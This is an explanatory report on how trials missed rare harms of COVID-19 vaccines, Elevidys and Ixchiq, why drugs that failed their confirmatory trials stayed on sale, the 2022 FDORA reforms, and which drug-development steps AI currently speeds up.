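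The risk may also vary between populations. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports two cases, both mild, among more than 9.5 million people who received the same vaccine in South Africa. At the US rate, we would expect about 30 cases. The reason for the difference is not settled, and doctors there may have missed some cases.

When the pause ended, the vaccine returned for all adults with a warning. CDC's estimates at the time showed that the balance of benefits and risks depended heavily on age. For every million doses given to women aged 50 and over, the agency expected the vaccine to prevent 394 COVID-19 deaths and cause one case of the clotting syndrome. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, it expected the vaccine to prevent six deaths and 297 hospital stays and cause seven cases.

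These comparisons were with getting no vaccine. By late 2021 most Americans could easily get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, which did not carry a comparable risk, and CDC recommended those instead. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine had become a worse choice even though its risk per dose had not changed. In May 2022, FDA limited it mainly to adults who could not take or get another vaccine, and in June 2023 the agency revoked its authorization at the company's request.

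### Heart inflammation in young men

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make a protein from the virus. They can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, usually within days of the second dose.

*Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,626 cases after about 354 million doses, or fewer than five per million. The risk varied widely by age and sex. After the second Pfizer dose, the rate was 106 per million among boys aged 16 and 17, 71 among boys aged 12 to 15, and 52 among men aged 18 to 24. Girls had roughly a tenth of the boys' rate, and the rate among men over 50 was below one per million.

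Most of the young patients went to hospital, and 87 percent no longer had symptoms when they left. Some still had abnormal heart scans months later, and doctors are not sure what those mean for the patients' health.

Pfizer's trial in 12-to-15-year-olds gave the vaccine to 1,131 children, about half of them boys, so we would expect about 0.04 cases. Its main trial vaccinated nearly 22,000 people, most of them adults. If all of them had been boys of 16 and 17, the group at highest risk, we would expect about two cases, with about a 90 percent chance of at least one. But enrolling only them would have been a strange design in 2020, when the disease was mostly killing old people.

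Surveillance worked well for myocarditis after Covid vaccination. Israel's health ministry reported a possible link in spring 2021, when vaccination had reached young men. The FDA added a warning on June 25, about six months after it first authorized a Covid vaccine. It had opened Pfizer's vaccine to children aged 12 to 15 less than seven weeks before the warning. Health records confirmed the link that spontaneous reports had suggested.

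The findings also changed how doctors used the vaccines. Several Nordic countries stopped giving Moderna's to young men that October because its rate appeared higher. Canadian data suggested that a longer gap between doses lowered the risk, and in February 2022 CDC advised that eight weeks might be best for males aged 12 to 39. The label FDA required in 2025 lists a rate of about 27 per million doses for the 2023–2024 vaccines in males aged 12 to 24. That is well below the 2021 rates, but by then people were mostly getting single doses long after their previous ones.

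CDC estimated in June 2021 that a million second vaccine doses in males aged 12 to 29 would cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis and prevent 560 hospital stays and six deaths from COVID-19. CDC assumed the infection rates of that spring and that many people had no immunity. Once most young men had been infected, doses prevented fewer hospital stays and deaths but still carried some risk of myocarditis.

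### Deaths the vaccines prevented

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ by a factor of almost eight. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated how the virus would have spread without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in one year, or 19.8 million when they included deaths that countries had not recorded as COVID-19. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, estimated 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4 million) over nearly four years. They assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected and that the vaccines protected less well. The gap is unlikely to close because nobody can observe how the pandemic would have gone without vaccines.

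Even on the lower estimate, one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, the benefit far exceeds the harms. If Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had matched that average in the US, it would have prevented more than 3,000 deaths, compared with the nine from clots. This comparison is rough because the average covers many vaccines and countries. If a company had waited until it had tested 930,000 people, the delay would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

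Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of the lives saved were those of people aged 60 and over, and that only a few hundred worldwide were those of people under 20. Myocarditis, however, mostly affected the young. The case for early access was therefore overwhelming for a man of 75 but much closer for a healthy boy of 16, a difference that a single figure for lives saved per dose doesn't show.

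### Hydroxychloroquine and bamlanivimab

FDA used the same emergency power to authorize a treatment that did not work. On March 28, 2020, it authorized hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. The law required only that the drugs "may be effective". The evidence was mostly laboratory work and small studies, including a widely publicized French study with 36 patients and no random assignment.

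Doctors had used hydroxychloroquine for decades against malaria and lupus, so its side effects were well known. One is a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. FDA warned about it again in April after reports from COVID-19 patients, some of whom were taking a second drug with the same effect. Nobody knew whether hydroxychloroquine helped patients with COVID-19. Weeks of use in hospitals did not settle this, because doctors chose who received it, and studies of their records disagreed.

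The British RECOVERY trial took about ten weeks to settle whether hydroxychloroquine helped patients hospitalized with COVID-19. It randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25 percent of the usual-care group had died. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out any large benefit. The trial stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine group on June 5, and FDA revoked the drug's authorization on June 15.

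Hydroxychloroquine's faults could be detected without wide use. Deaths within 28 days are common among hospital patients and quick to observe, so a trial that randomly assigned the drug needed only a few thousand people. The authorization gave patients access to the drug a few months before results showed that it had not helped them.

Eli Lilly's antibody bamlanivimab went wrong for a different reason. The drug attaches to the COVID-19 virus and stops it from entering cells. FDA authorized it on November 9, 2020, for people with mild COVID-19 who were likely to get worse. In the trial behind the decision, about 3 percent of such patients needed hospital or emergency room care after receiving the antibody, compared with 10 percent after a placebo.

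Variants of the virus then spread with mutations at the spot where the antibody attaches, and the antibody barely worked against them in laboratory tests. The share of US virus samples expected to be resistant rose from about 5 percent in mid-January 2021 to about 20 percent in mid-March. FDA revoked the authorization for use of bamlanivimab on its own on April 16, and doctors moved to combinations of antibodies.

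The 2020 trial's result may well have been correct for the virus circulating that year. A trial ten times the size would have measured the antibody's effect more precisely, but only against a virus that soon changed. Scientists quickly tested which mutations would stop the antibody from working, but they still had to track which of those mutations were spreading.

### Elevidys in boys who could not walk

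The conditions in which a product is used can also change when regulators approve it for new patients. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which boys gradually lose muscle, usually stop walking by their early teens and die young. A single infusion delivers a shortened gene for the missing muscle protein inside a harmless virus.

FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged 4 and 5 who could walk. The surrogate endpoint was the amount of the shortened protein in their muscles. The confirmatory trial then failed on its main measure, a movement score, though some secondary measures looked better. In June 2024, FDA nevertheless extended the approval to patients aged 4 and over, including those who could no longer walk. The agency had data on very few patients who could no longer walk, and its approval for them was still based on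 the amount of protein.

Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure in the first half of 2025 after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (DMD). In both cases, liver enzymes rose sharply and the patient was hospitalized within two months of the infusion, according to *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) from AABB, an association for blood banks and related therapies.

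Doctors already knew that Elevidys could injure the liver, and its label carried a warning. The new patients were older and heavier. The dose rises with body weight, so a boy of 60 kilograms receives three times as much virus as one of 20 kilograms, and much of it ends up in the liver. The larger dose probably contributed to the deaths, although two cases are too few to prove it.

Sarepta, the manufacturer, had treated about 140 patients who could not walk, two of whom died. That is a rate of about 1 in 70, but with so few deaths the true risk could be from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 20. If the risk were 1 in 70, a trial of 20 such patients would have a 75 percent chance of no deaths. A trial would need about 210 patients to have a 95 percent chance of at least one death.

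Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for these patients after the second death, and in July 2025 it briefly stopped all US shipments under pressure from FDA. That November, FDA added a boxed warning and limited Elevidys to patients aged 4 and over who can walk. The new rules also include weekly liver tests for three months, according to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors. FDA also ordered a study that will follow about 200 patients for at least a year. Two hundred is close to the number needed to detect a risk of 1 in 70, but under the new label most of the patients will presumably be boys who can walk.

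Elevidys remains on sale, but *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) describes falling sales and new competitors. The restriction takes the treatment away from boys who cannot walk. It had never been shown to help them, but their families have few alternatives.

### Ixchiq in people over 65

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain and is most dangerous to newborns and older people. Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, was the first vaccine against it. It contains a weakened live virus that multiplies briefly in the body. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2023 for adults at increased risk of exposure, because nearly everyone in the trial had developed antibodies.

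The chikungunya vaccine trial vaccinated 3,082 people, of whom only 346 were 65 or older and only 59 were 75 or older. But Hills, Sutter and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine* that older people received more than half of the 13,891 doses sold in the US in 2024. The six people who had serious adverse events affecting the brain, nerves or heart were all men of 65 or older, and they fell ill three to five days after the injection. The rate in that age group was 82 per 100,000 doses, with a confidence interval from 30 to 180.

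*Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults* (De Sá, Machado and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trial could have detected this harm. At the US rate, the trial's 346 older participants had about a 25 percent chance of including at least one such case. For a 95 percent chance, the trial would have needed about 3,650 older participants, slightly more than the 3,082 people it vaccinated. If all 3,082 had been over 65, the chance would have been 92 percent.

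The trial did contain hints. A 66-year-old man went into hospital with an irregular heartbeat and very low sodium, which investigators attributed to the vaccine. The FDA notes that 1.6 percent of vaccinated people had a severe chikungunya-like illness, compared with nobody on placebo. But a pooled analysis of the trials concluded that the vaccine was about as safe in older people as in younger ones, although this is hard to know from so few older participants.

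In April 2025, during a large chikungunya outbreak, the French island of La Réunion began vaccinating older residents. The campaign vaccinated 6,418 adults, about 4,500 of them over 65, before the authorities stopped vaccinating that age group after several people became seriously ill. *Fatal Adverse Event After VLA1553 Chikungunya Vaccination in an Elderly Patient* describes an 84-year-old man who had lived independently. He developed a fever three days after his injection, then confusion and kidney failure, and died. Genetic sequencing identified the vaccine's strain of the virus in his blood and spinal fluid, so the vaccine was almost certainly the cause.

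Antibodies that block type I interferons, the proteins the body uses to slow a virus early in an infection, may explain some of the cases. Gervais, Bastard and colleagues (2026), in *Type I IFN autoantibodies underlie chikungunya live-attenuated vaccine encephalitis*, tested five patients from La Réunion. All three with brain inflammation had these antibodies, and the other two had none. The antibodies are rare in young people and become more common after 70. In 2021, the same group found them in about a third of people with life-threatening reactions to the live yellow fever vaccine. Three patients are weak evidence, though, and the researchers estimate that perhaps 10 to 20 vaccinated people over 65 on the island had similar antibody levels, most of whom did not become seriously ill.

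In May 2025, FDA recommended pausing the vaccine for people aged 60 and over. It lifted the pause on August 6 with stronger warnings, then suspended the license on August 22. Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's center for vaccines and biologics, explained the suspension in a memo. The reporting system held 32 serious cases worldwide, including 21 hospital stays and three deaths. He considered only one of the deaths highly likely to be due to the vaccine. Four reports were new since early August. One concerned a 55-year-old man with signs of meningitis or encephalitis, which Prasad took as further evidence that the danger was not confined to older people.

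Prasad, in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, puts the rate of serious reports at one per 738 doses in older adults and one per 4,708 in younger ones. But his comparison of benefits and risks uses much higher rates, especially for the young, and he does not explain the difference. The table shows both, per 100,000 doses, for travelers to an outbreak like La Réunion's. (The last column converts his reported rates.)

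| Traveler | Hospital stays prevented | Serious events in FDA's comparison | Serious events at the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, up to 4 weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Under 65, 6 months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 or older, up to 4 weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 65 or older, 6 months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

On either set of rates, the vaccine looks like a bad choice for a short trip. For a six-month stay, the reported rates reverse FDA's conclusion in both age groups, but they may be too low because many cases go unreported. The benefit estimate also assumes that the vaccine prevents 97 percent of disease, which nobody had shown because the confirmatory trials were unfinished. At the reported rates, the vaccine would have to prevent at least 60 percent of disease for its benefit to exceed its harm in older people on a long stay. Stopping vaccination for most American travelers was easy to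 defend, but the evidence for a complete suspension was weaker than it appears in the memo.

Valneva gave up the US license in January 2026. FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026) released the company from the US requirement to complete its unfinished studies. These included the study best suited to measuring the risk, a randomized trial that was to look for severe reactions in at least 10,000 vaccinated people.

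Britain followed in October 2026. MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026), a notice from the British regulator, concludes that the benefits for UK travelers no longer outweigh the risks. Valneva (2026) says that the decision rested on known data and that the vaccine remains authorized in the European Union, Canada and Brazil. Brazil allows it only for adults aged 18 to 59 at increased risk of exposure. By August, a pilot program there had given about 48,000 doses of a locally made version. Part of the disagreement between countries is reasonable, because a Brazilian in an outbreak area has much more to gain from the vaccine than a tourist from London.

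### What a different trial could have found

The number of people needed to see a single case, which is seldom enough to establish a harm, varies enormously between these products:

| Harm | Estimated rate | Recipients needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting syndrome after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 3.23 per million | 930,000 |
| Myocarditis in boys aged 16–17 after a second Pfizer dose | 106 per million | 28,000 |
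| Serious events after Ixchiq at 65 or older | 82 per 100,000 | 3,650 |
| Fatal liver failure after Elevidys in patients who cannot walk | about 1 in 70 | 210 |

The clotting syndrome was too rare for any practical trial to detect, so only mass use could reveal it. Regulators did about as well as could be hoped by catching it within seven weeks. A trial could in principle have detected myocarditis, but it would have needed 28,000 teenage boys, as many people as a whole vaccine trial, to serve a group at low risk from the disease.

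Ixchiq and Elevidys are different, because their harms were not especially rare in the kinds of patient affected. Valneva could have enrolled more people over 65 without making its trial much bigger. This would have been reasonable to ask for, since older people were likely customers and doctors already knew that live yellow fever vaccine was more dangerous to them. For Elevidys, finding 210 patients with a rare disease is hard, but FDA could have asked for a larger study of boys who cannot walk before extending the approval to them. Evidence of both products' harms came from ordinary use, though broader trials could have provided it under closer observation.

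## Why did drugs that failed their follow-up trials stay on sale for years?

Elevidys missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial but stayed on the market. Other drugs lost their approvals after failing such trials, though patients often took them for years before there was a result, and sometimes for years afterwards.

### How a better measurement can hide a worse outcome

A surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of patients' actual outcomes, can improve without helping patients. Sometimes the measurement is only a sign of the disease, as a fever is a sign of pneumonia, and lowering it doesn't treat the disease. Sometimes the disease does damage in several ways and the drug blocks only one. The most dangerous case is when a drug improves the measurement as intended but injures patients in another way.

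The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, although nobody had shown that this saved lives.

The investigators recruited 2,309 survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and looked for a drug that suppressed those beats in each person, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only the 1,727 people for whom they found such a drug entered the main comparison and were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

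The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 people on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). At the placebo rate, about 26 of the 755 would have died, so the drugs caused about 37 more deaths than they prevented, or one for about every 20 people treated. If suppressing the extra beats saved anyone, the drugs killed even more people than that. The most likely explanation is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in scarred or oxygen-starved muscle.

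This harm was common enough and appeared early enough for a trial of 1,500 people to detect it in ten months. Doctors had missed it because their patients were already at high risk of dying, and a doctor who lost one would naturally blame the heart disease. Detecting the harm therefore required comparing deaths against a control group.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors were right to stop giving flecainide to patients like those in CAST, but wrong to apply the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was little direct evidence.

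### Five early approvals that ended

FDA approved encainide and flecainide before accelerated approval existed. Five drugs that later took that route show how differently a confirmatory trial can go.

**Bevacizumab (Avastin)** stops tumors from growing new blood vessels. In the trial behind its approval for breast cancer in February 2008, the median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was 11.3 months with the drug and 5.8 months without it. In later trials the gain was about one to three months, and patients on the drug did not live longer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival benefit to deaths caused by the treatment. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the breast cancer approval in November 2011.

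**Makena** is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. In the first trial, 37 percent of women on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. In February 2011, the FDA accepted this reduction in early births as a predictor of healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, which enrolled about 1,700 women, found no improvement in early births or in the babies' health. In that trial, 11.0 percent of women on the drug delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo. The placebo group in the first trial had an unusually high rate of early births, which may have made the drug look more effective than it was.

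**Melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto)** is a chemotherapy for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2021 because the cancer responded in about a quarter of 97 patients, in a trial with no control group. The confirmatory trial compared it with an existing drug, pomalidomide. Pepaxto held the cancer back about two months longer, but median survival was about 20 months with Pepaxto and 25 with pomalidomide. The difference in deaths could have been due to chance, but it favored pomalidomide even though Pepaxto had done better on the surrogate measure. FDA warned doctors about the result five months after approving the drug.

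**Voxelotor (Oxbryta)** treats sickle cell disease, in which misshapen red blood cells break down and block small vessels. The FDA approved it in November 2019 because it raised hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The drug works by making hemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly, and some hematologists had warned that raising hemoglobin this way might not deliver more oxygen to the body. In a follow-up trial in children at risk of stroke, eight patients on the drug died, compared with two on placebo. Pfizer withdrew Oxbryta worldwide in September 2024, citing more deaths among patients taking it and more of the painful crises the disease causes.

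**Lurbinectedin (Zepzelca)** won accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after platinum chemotherapy, again because tumors shrank. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports results from LAGOON, its 724-person confirmatory trial. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone, 10.7 months with older chemotherapy, and 10.9 months with a lower dose of Zepzelca plus one of the older drugs. FDA withdrew the approval on September 30, 2026. Zepzelca remains approved as maintenance treatment alongside another drug, a use that a separate trial supports.

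The table splits each drug's time under accelerated approval into the periods before and after its follow-up results became known. For bevacizumab, we count the results as known when the company sent them to FDA, and for Oxbryta, when European regulators opened a review of the deaths.

| Drug | Early measurement | Approval to result | Result to withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab, breast cancer | Time until the cancer grew | 21 months | 24 months | 3 years 9 months |
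| Makena | Delivery before 37 weeks | 97 months | 49 months | 12 years 2 months |
| Pepaxto | Response of the cancer | 5 months | 31 months | 3 years |
| Oxbryta | Hemoglobin level | 56 months | 2 months | 4 years 10 months |
| Zepzelca, first use | Tumor shrinkage | 72 months | 3.5 months | 6 years 3 months |

Pepaxto's figures overstate how long patients could get the drug, because its maker stopped selling it in the US in October 2021 and then spent more than two years contesting the withdrawal of its approval.

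### The harm in a drug that does nothing

Patients accept the side effects of a cancer drug because they hope to live longer. If the drug doesn't lengthen or improve their lives, they go through the infections and hospital stays it causes for no benefit. Even a drug with mild side effects can do harm if patients take it instead of a treatment that works.

Ravi Parikh and colleagues measured how often this kind of replacement may have happened. They studied the records of 4,342 patients with cancers for which FDA had given one of three immune therapies accelerated approval, then withdrawn it after a negative trial. The approvals lasted a median of 46 months. According to *Study*, from the news service of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, doctors started one of these drugs 1,361 times while the approvals were in force. The drugs' share of new treatments fell from 35.5 percent to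 15.7 percent after the negative results were published, but for stomach cancer it was still 39 percent.

Patients in a confirmatory trial are also protected by an independent board that reviews the results as they come in and can stop the trial, as happened in CAST. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that people taking the same drug on prescription have no such board.

A failed trial does not always mean that patients were worse off. In LAGOON, 35 percent of people on Zepzelca alone had severe side effects from treatment, compared with 64 percent on the older chemotherapy. Some patients might reasonably have preferred the gentler drug even knowing it would not help them live longer, but that comparison was not available to them until June 2026.

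### Why the trials ran late

In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which oversees FDA, published *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a review of 278 approvals from 1992 to 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

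The 35 approvals with overdue trials are a third of those with unfinished trials and 13 percent of all accelerated approvals. Some news reports have wrongly treated all 104 trials as late, and others have said that a third of all accelerated approvals had missed their dates. The count of 35 also leaves out trials that companies finished late. HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline* describes research finding that trials completed since 2012 generally missed FDA's deadline and ended a median of about 3.5 years after approval.

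Many trials were late because they started late. An NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2022) found that 50 of the outstanding trials, or 42 percent, had started more than a year after approval or had not started at all. Nineteen had not started three or more years after approval, and four had not started after more than ten.

Trials also enroll patients slowly once doctors can prescribe the drug being tested. Patients who join must have extra scans and blood tests and may be assigned to the older treatment, when they could get the new drug by prescription outside the trial. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, a former FDA cancer official, said in Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* that it may be unrealistic to expect seriously ill people to enroll on those terms. Doctors who already believe in the drug may also be reluctant to have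 their patients' treatment assigned at random.

The company has little reason to hurry either. Parikh and colleagues found that across 29 cancer uses, prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only one more point after full approval. Since accelerated approval brings nearly all the sales, a company can spend a great deal on a confirmatory trial and gain very little.

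Companies tend to verify a drug's benefit much sooner when the confirmatory trial starts before approval. In a 2018 analysis of 93 cancer uses, cited by Precision Medicine Online, companies with a confirmatory trial already running at approval verified the benefit in a median of 3.1 years, compared with 5.5 years for the others. Part of the 2.4-year gap is the head start itself, and well-organized companies may have both started their trials earlier and run them faster. But in a separate study, trials that began after approval took a median of 18.5 months to start, and nothing about the diseases required that delay.

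Companies can also finish follow-up trials faster by measuring an easier outcome. Parikh told Precision Medicine Online that companies were more likely to finish on time when FDA let them use endpoints other than survival or the time until the cancer grew. RAPS's *Accelerated approval in oncology* describes an FDA review in which 26 percent of the completed follow-up studies measured how many patients' tumors responded, usually the same kind of surrogate that had supported the approval.

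### Safety studies that never filled

The safety studies that FDA orders for drugs with ordinary approval run into similar trouble. In 2021 FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although its reviewers had objected that the safety data were limited. It ordered a study of 300 patients to look for liver damage, among other harms. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026, KFF Health News) reports that the company had enrolled 21 patients by the fall of 2025. If all 21 took the drug and none had liver damage, the true risk could be as high as 13 percent. Meanwhile, FDA learned of dozens of possible or probable cases from ordinary use, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing the drug.

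Hilzenrath found hundreds of such studies behind schedule in FDA's data on drugs and medical devices. But researchers who examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 found that companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials by the end of 2023, according to RAPS. Both findings can be true because those 88 trials covered only 59 drugs, while FDA tracks many more studies of many kinds. Companies in that group published the results of 94 percent of their completed efficacy trials but only 75 percent of their safety trials.

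Most studies are eventually closed, but not always because the company finished them. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* follows 1,636 studies that were open in September 2007, and by late 2024 only 34 were still open. Of the 1,553 studies that FDA's drug center oversees, companies had fulfilled 1,119, and FDA had released them from another 406. Some releases are sensible, for example when a drug has left the market or other research has answered the question, but those studies produced no evidence of their own.

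### Acting on a bad result

FDA was slow to act even after follow-up trials failed. Makena's trial failed in March 2019, and FDA proposed withdrawal 19 months later. The company contested this, and another 30 months passed before the approval ended. For bevacizumab, the dispute took 11 months. Companies have formally fought a withdrawal only three times, but others could delay withdrawing their drugs because FDA's procedure was cumbersome.

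Some of the delay came from real doubt about the evidence. FDA approved obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) in 2016 for a chronic liver disease. In 2024 its confirmatory trials failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, but in health records, patients on the drug appeared to do better than untreated patients. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, then asked the company to withdraw it in 2025 after finding further safety problems. The patients in the health records had not been randomly assigned to treatment, so the comparison was weak grounds for setting the trials aside. But a hasty withdrawal can also be a mistake when patients have few alternatives.

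A failed trial may not lead to withdrawal at all. Sarepta, the maker of Elevidys, sells several older drugs for the same muscle disease. FDA approved the first, Exondys 51, in 2016, when treated boys had less than 1 percent of the normal level of the missing muscle protein. Key FDA staff had thought that about 10 percent would be needed to predict a benefit. In November 2025 Sarepta published confirmatory results for two of its other older drugs for the disease. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between boys on the drugs and boys on placebo was not statistically significant. The company still planned to seek full approval.

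### What the 2022 law changed

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm). FDA's advisers had voted against ordinary approval, and the agency then granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared a protein from the brain.

FDORA lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Under FDA's later guidance, a trial generally counts as under way if it has started enrolling patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

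The effect of these powers depends largely on whether FDA uses them. The law professor Robin Feldman described them as "discretionary rather than mandatory" in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023). In September 2025 FDA granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, an inherited disease with fewer than 150 known patients in the US, before the company had begun enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial. The company had hoped to pay for the trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval. Because it had so few patients and so little money, a strict rule requiring enrollment to begin before approval might have prevented both the approval and the trial.

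The inspector general has also questioned FDA's judgment about which drugs to approve. In a 2025 review of 24 drugs, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies problems with three (Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena). FDA approved all three despite objections from its reviewers, its advisers or both. For two of them, it considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. The inspector general recommended that FDA define when its new accelerated approval council must advise on a drug. FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without action.

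The process has shown signs of improvement since the law passed. FDA withdrew Pepaxto's approval seven months after proposing to do so, in the first case that a company contested under the new procedure. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also report that FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal was 9.5 years for cancer drugs approved from 1992 to 2013 and 3.2 years for those approved from 2014 to 2024.

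FDORA accounts for only part of the improvement. HHS OIG reported in 2022 that half of all withdrawals to that point had come since January 2021, so FDA had become stricter before Congress acted. The fall from 9.5 to 3.2 years also overstates the improvement, because any slow withdrawals among the recent approvals have yet to happen. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 110 approvals still awaiting a decision at the end of 2024, 23 of them more than about five years old. It will take several more years to learn whether trials of drugs approved under the new rules finish sooner.

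### How much of the wait was biological?

Researchers can't count deaths or births before they happen, but the rest of the wait depends on companies and FDA.

Makena most clearly separates the time needed to observe outcomes from the other delays. Women joined the confirmatory trial around the fourth or fifth month of pregnancy, and researchers knew how each mother and baby had fared about six months later, yet the approval lasted 146 months. The trial was already enrolling when FDA approved the drug, which would have met the main requirement of the 2022 law, but it didn't fill until 2018. Enrollment was slow because American doctors were already using the hormone and few American women wanted to risk a placebo, so most participants came from other countries. To prevent such a delay with a similar drug, FDA would have to require that the trial be full, or nearly full, before approval.

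For Zepzelca, the course of the disease explains perhaps one of the six years, since half the patients in LAGOON died within 11 months. An earlier trial had failed in December 2020, but it tested a lower dose combined with another drug, so it didn't settle whether the approved treatment worked. LAGOON began about a year later. Most of the remaining time was spent enrolling 724 people and waiting for enough deaths to analyze the results. Using more clinics could have shortened enrollment.

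Bevacizumab's trials were well advanced at approval, and people with metastatic breast cancer often live for two years or more. Waiting for patients' outcomes therefore accounts for much of the 21 months before the results reached FDA, but not for the 24 months after. Across the five drugs, about 30 percent of the time came after the results were known, and for cancer drugs in general, starting the follow-up trial late was associated with a delay of more than two years. The time can't be divided exactly between biology and institutions, but institutions probably caused more than half of it for Makena, Zepzelca, bevacizumab and Pepaxto. Oxbryta is harder to judge, because the deaths built up during the trial and Pfizer acted within about two months of the European review.

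When a disease progresses slowly, more of the delay comes from waiting for outcomes. Even if the trials of PI3K inhibitors for slow-growing lymphomas had been fully enrolled and the regulator had acted promptly, it would have taken years to record enough deaths to compare survival.

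## Which steps of drug development does AI shorten today?

AI saves the most time before a drug is tested in people. During clinical trials, companies use it to find patients and draft documents faster, but patients still have to take the drug for as long as the trial requires. Nearly all the figures for time saved come from companies that sell the drugs or the software and have an interest in reporting large savings.

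### From target to candidate

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that researchers hope to block. AI systems search genetic data, laboratory results and published papers for proteins that seem to drive a disease. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used this approach to pick the protein TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

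Picking a target quickly helps only if the target is right, so a more useful measure than speed is how often the resulting drugs work in patients. Santoro (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached clinical trials. Their success rate in phase 2 was about 40 percent, which is ordinary for the industry. With so few molecules, BCG could have missed a real improvement, but there is no sign yet that AI chooses better targets than people do.

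AI has done much more for molecule design. Insilico reports taking about 18 months and $2.6 million to get from a target to a candidate ready for its first safety tests, work that traditionally took four to six years. The Insilico figures are the company's own, and the four-to-six-year range is for the industry in general, not for similar projects run without AI. A large saving is still plausible because, as Santoro points out, chemistry has firm rules and enormous libraries of past data, which machine learning needs.

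The next step is toxicology, in which researchers test the candidate on cells and animals. AI can flag some molecules as probably toxic before anyone makes them, which spares researchers a few experiments, but the rest take as long as before. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is among the most prominent optimists about AI in medicine. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he accepts that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that animal experiments can take months or more.

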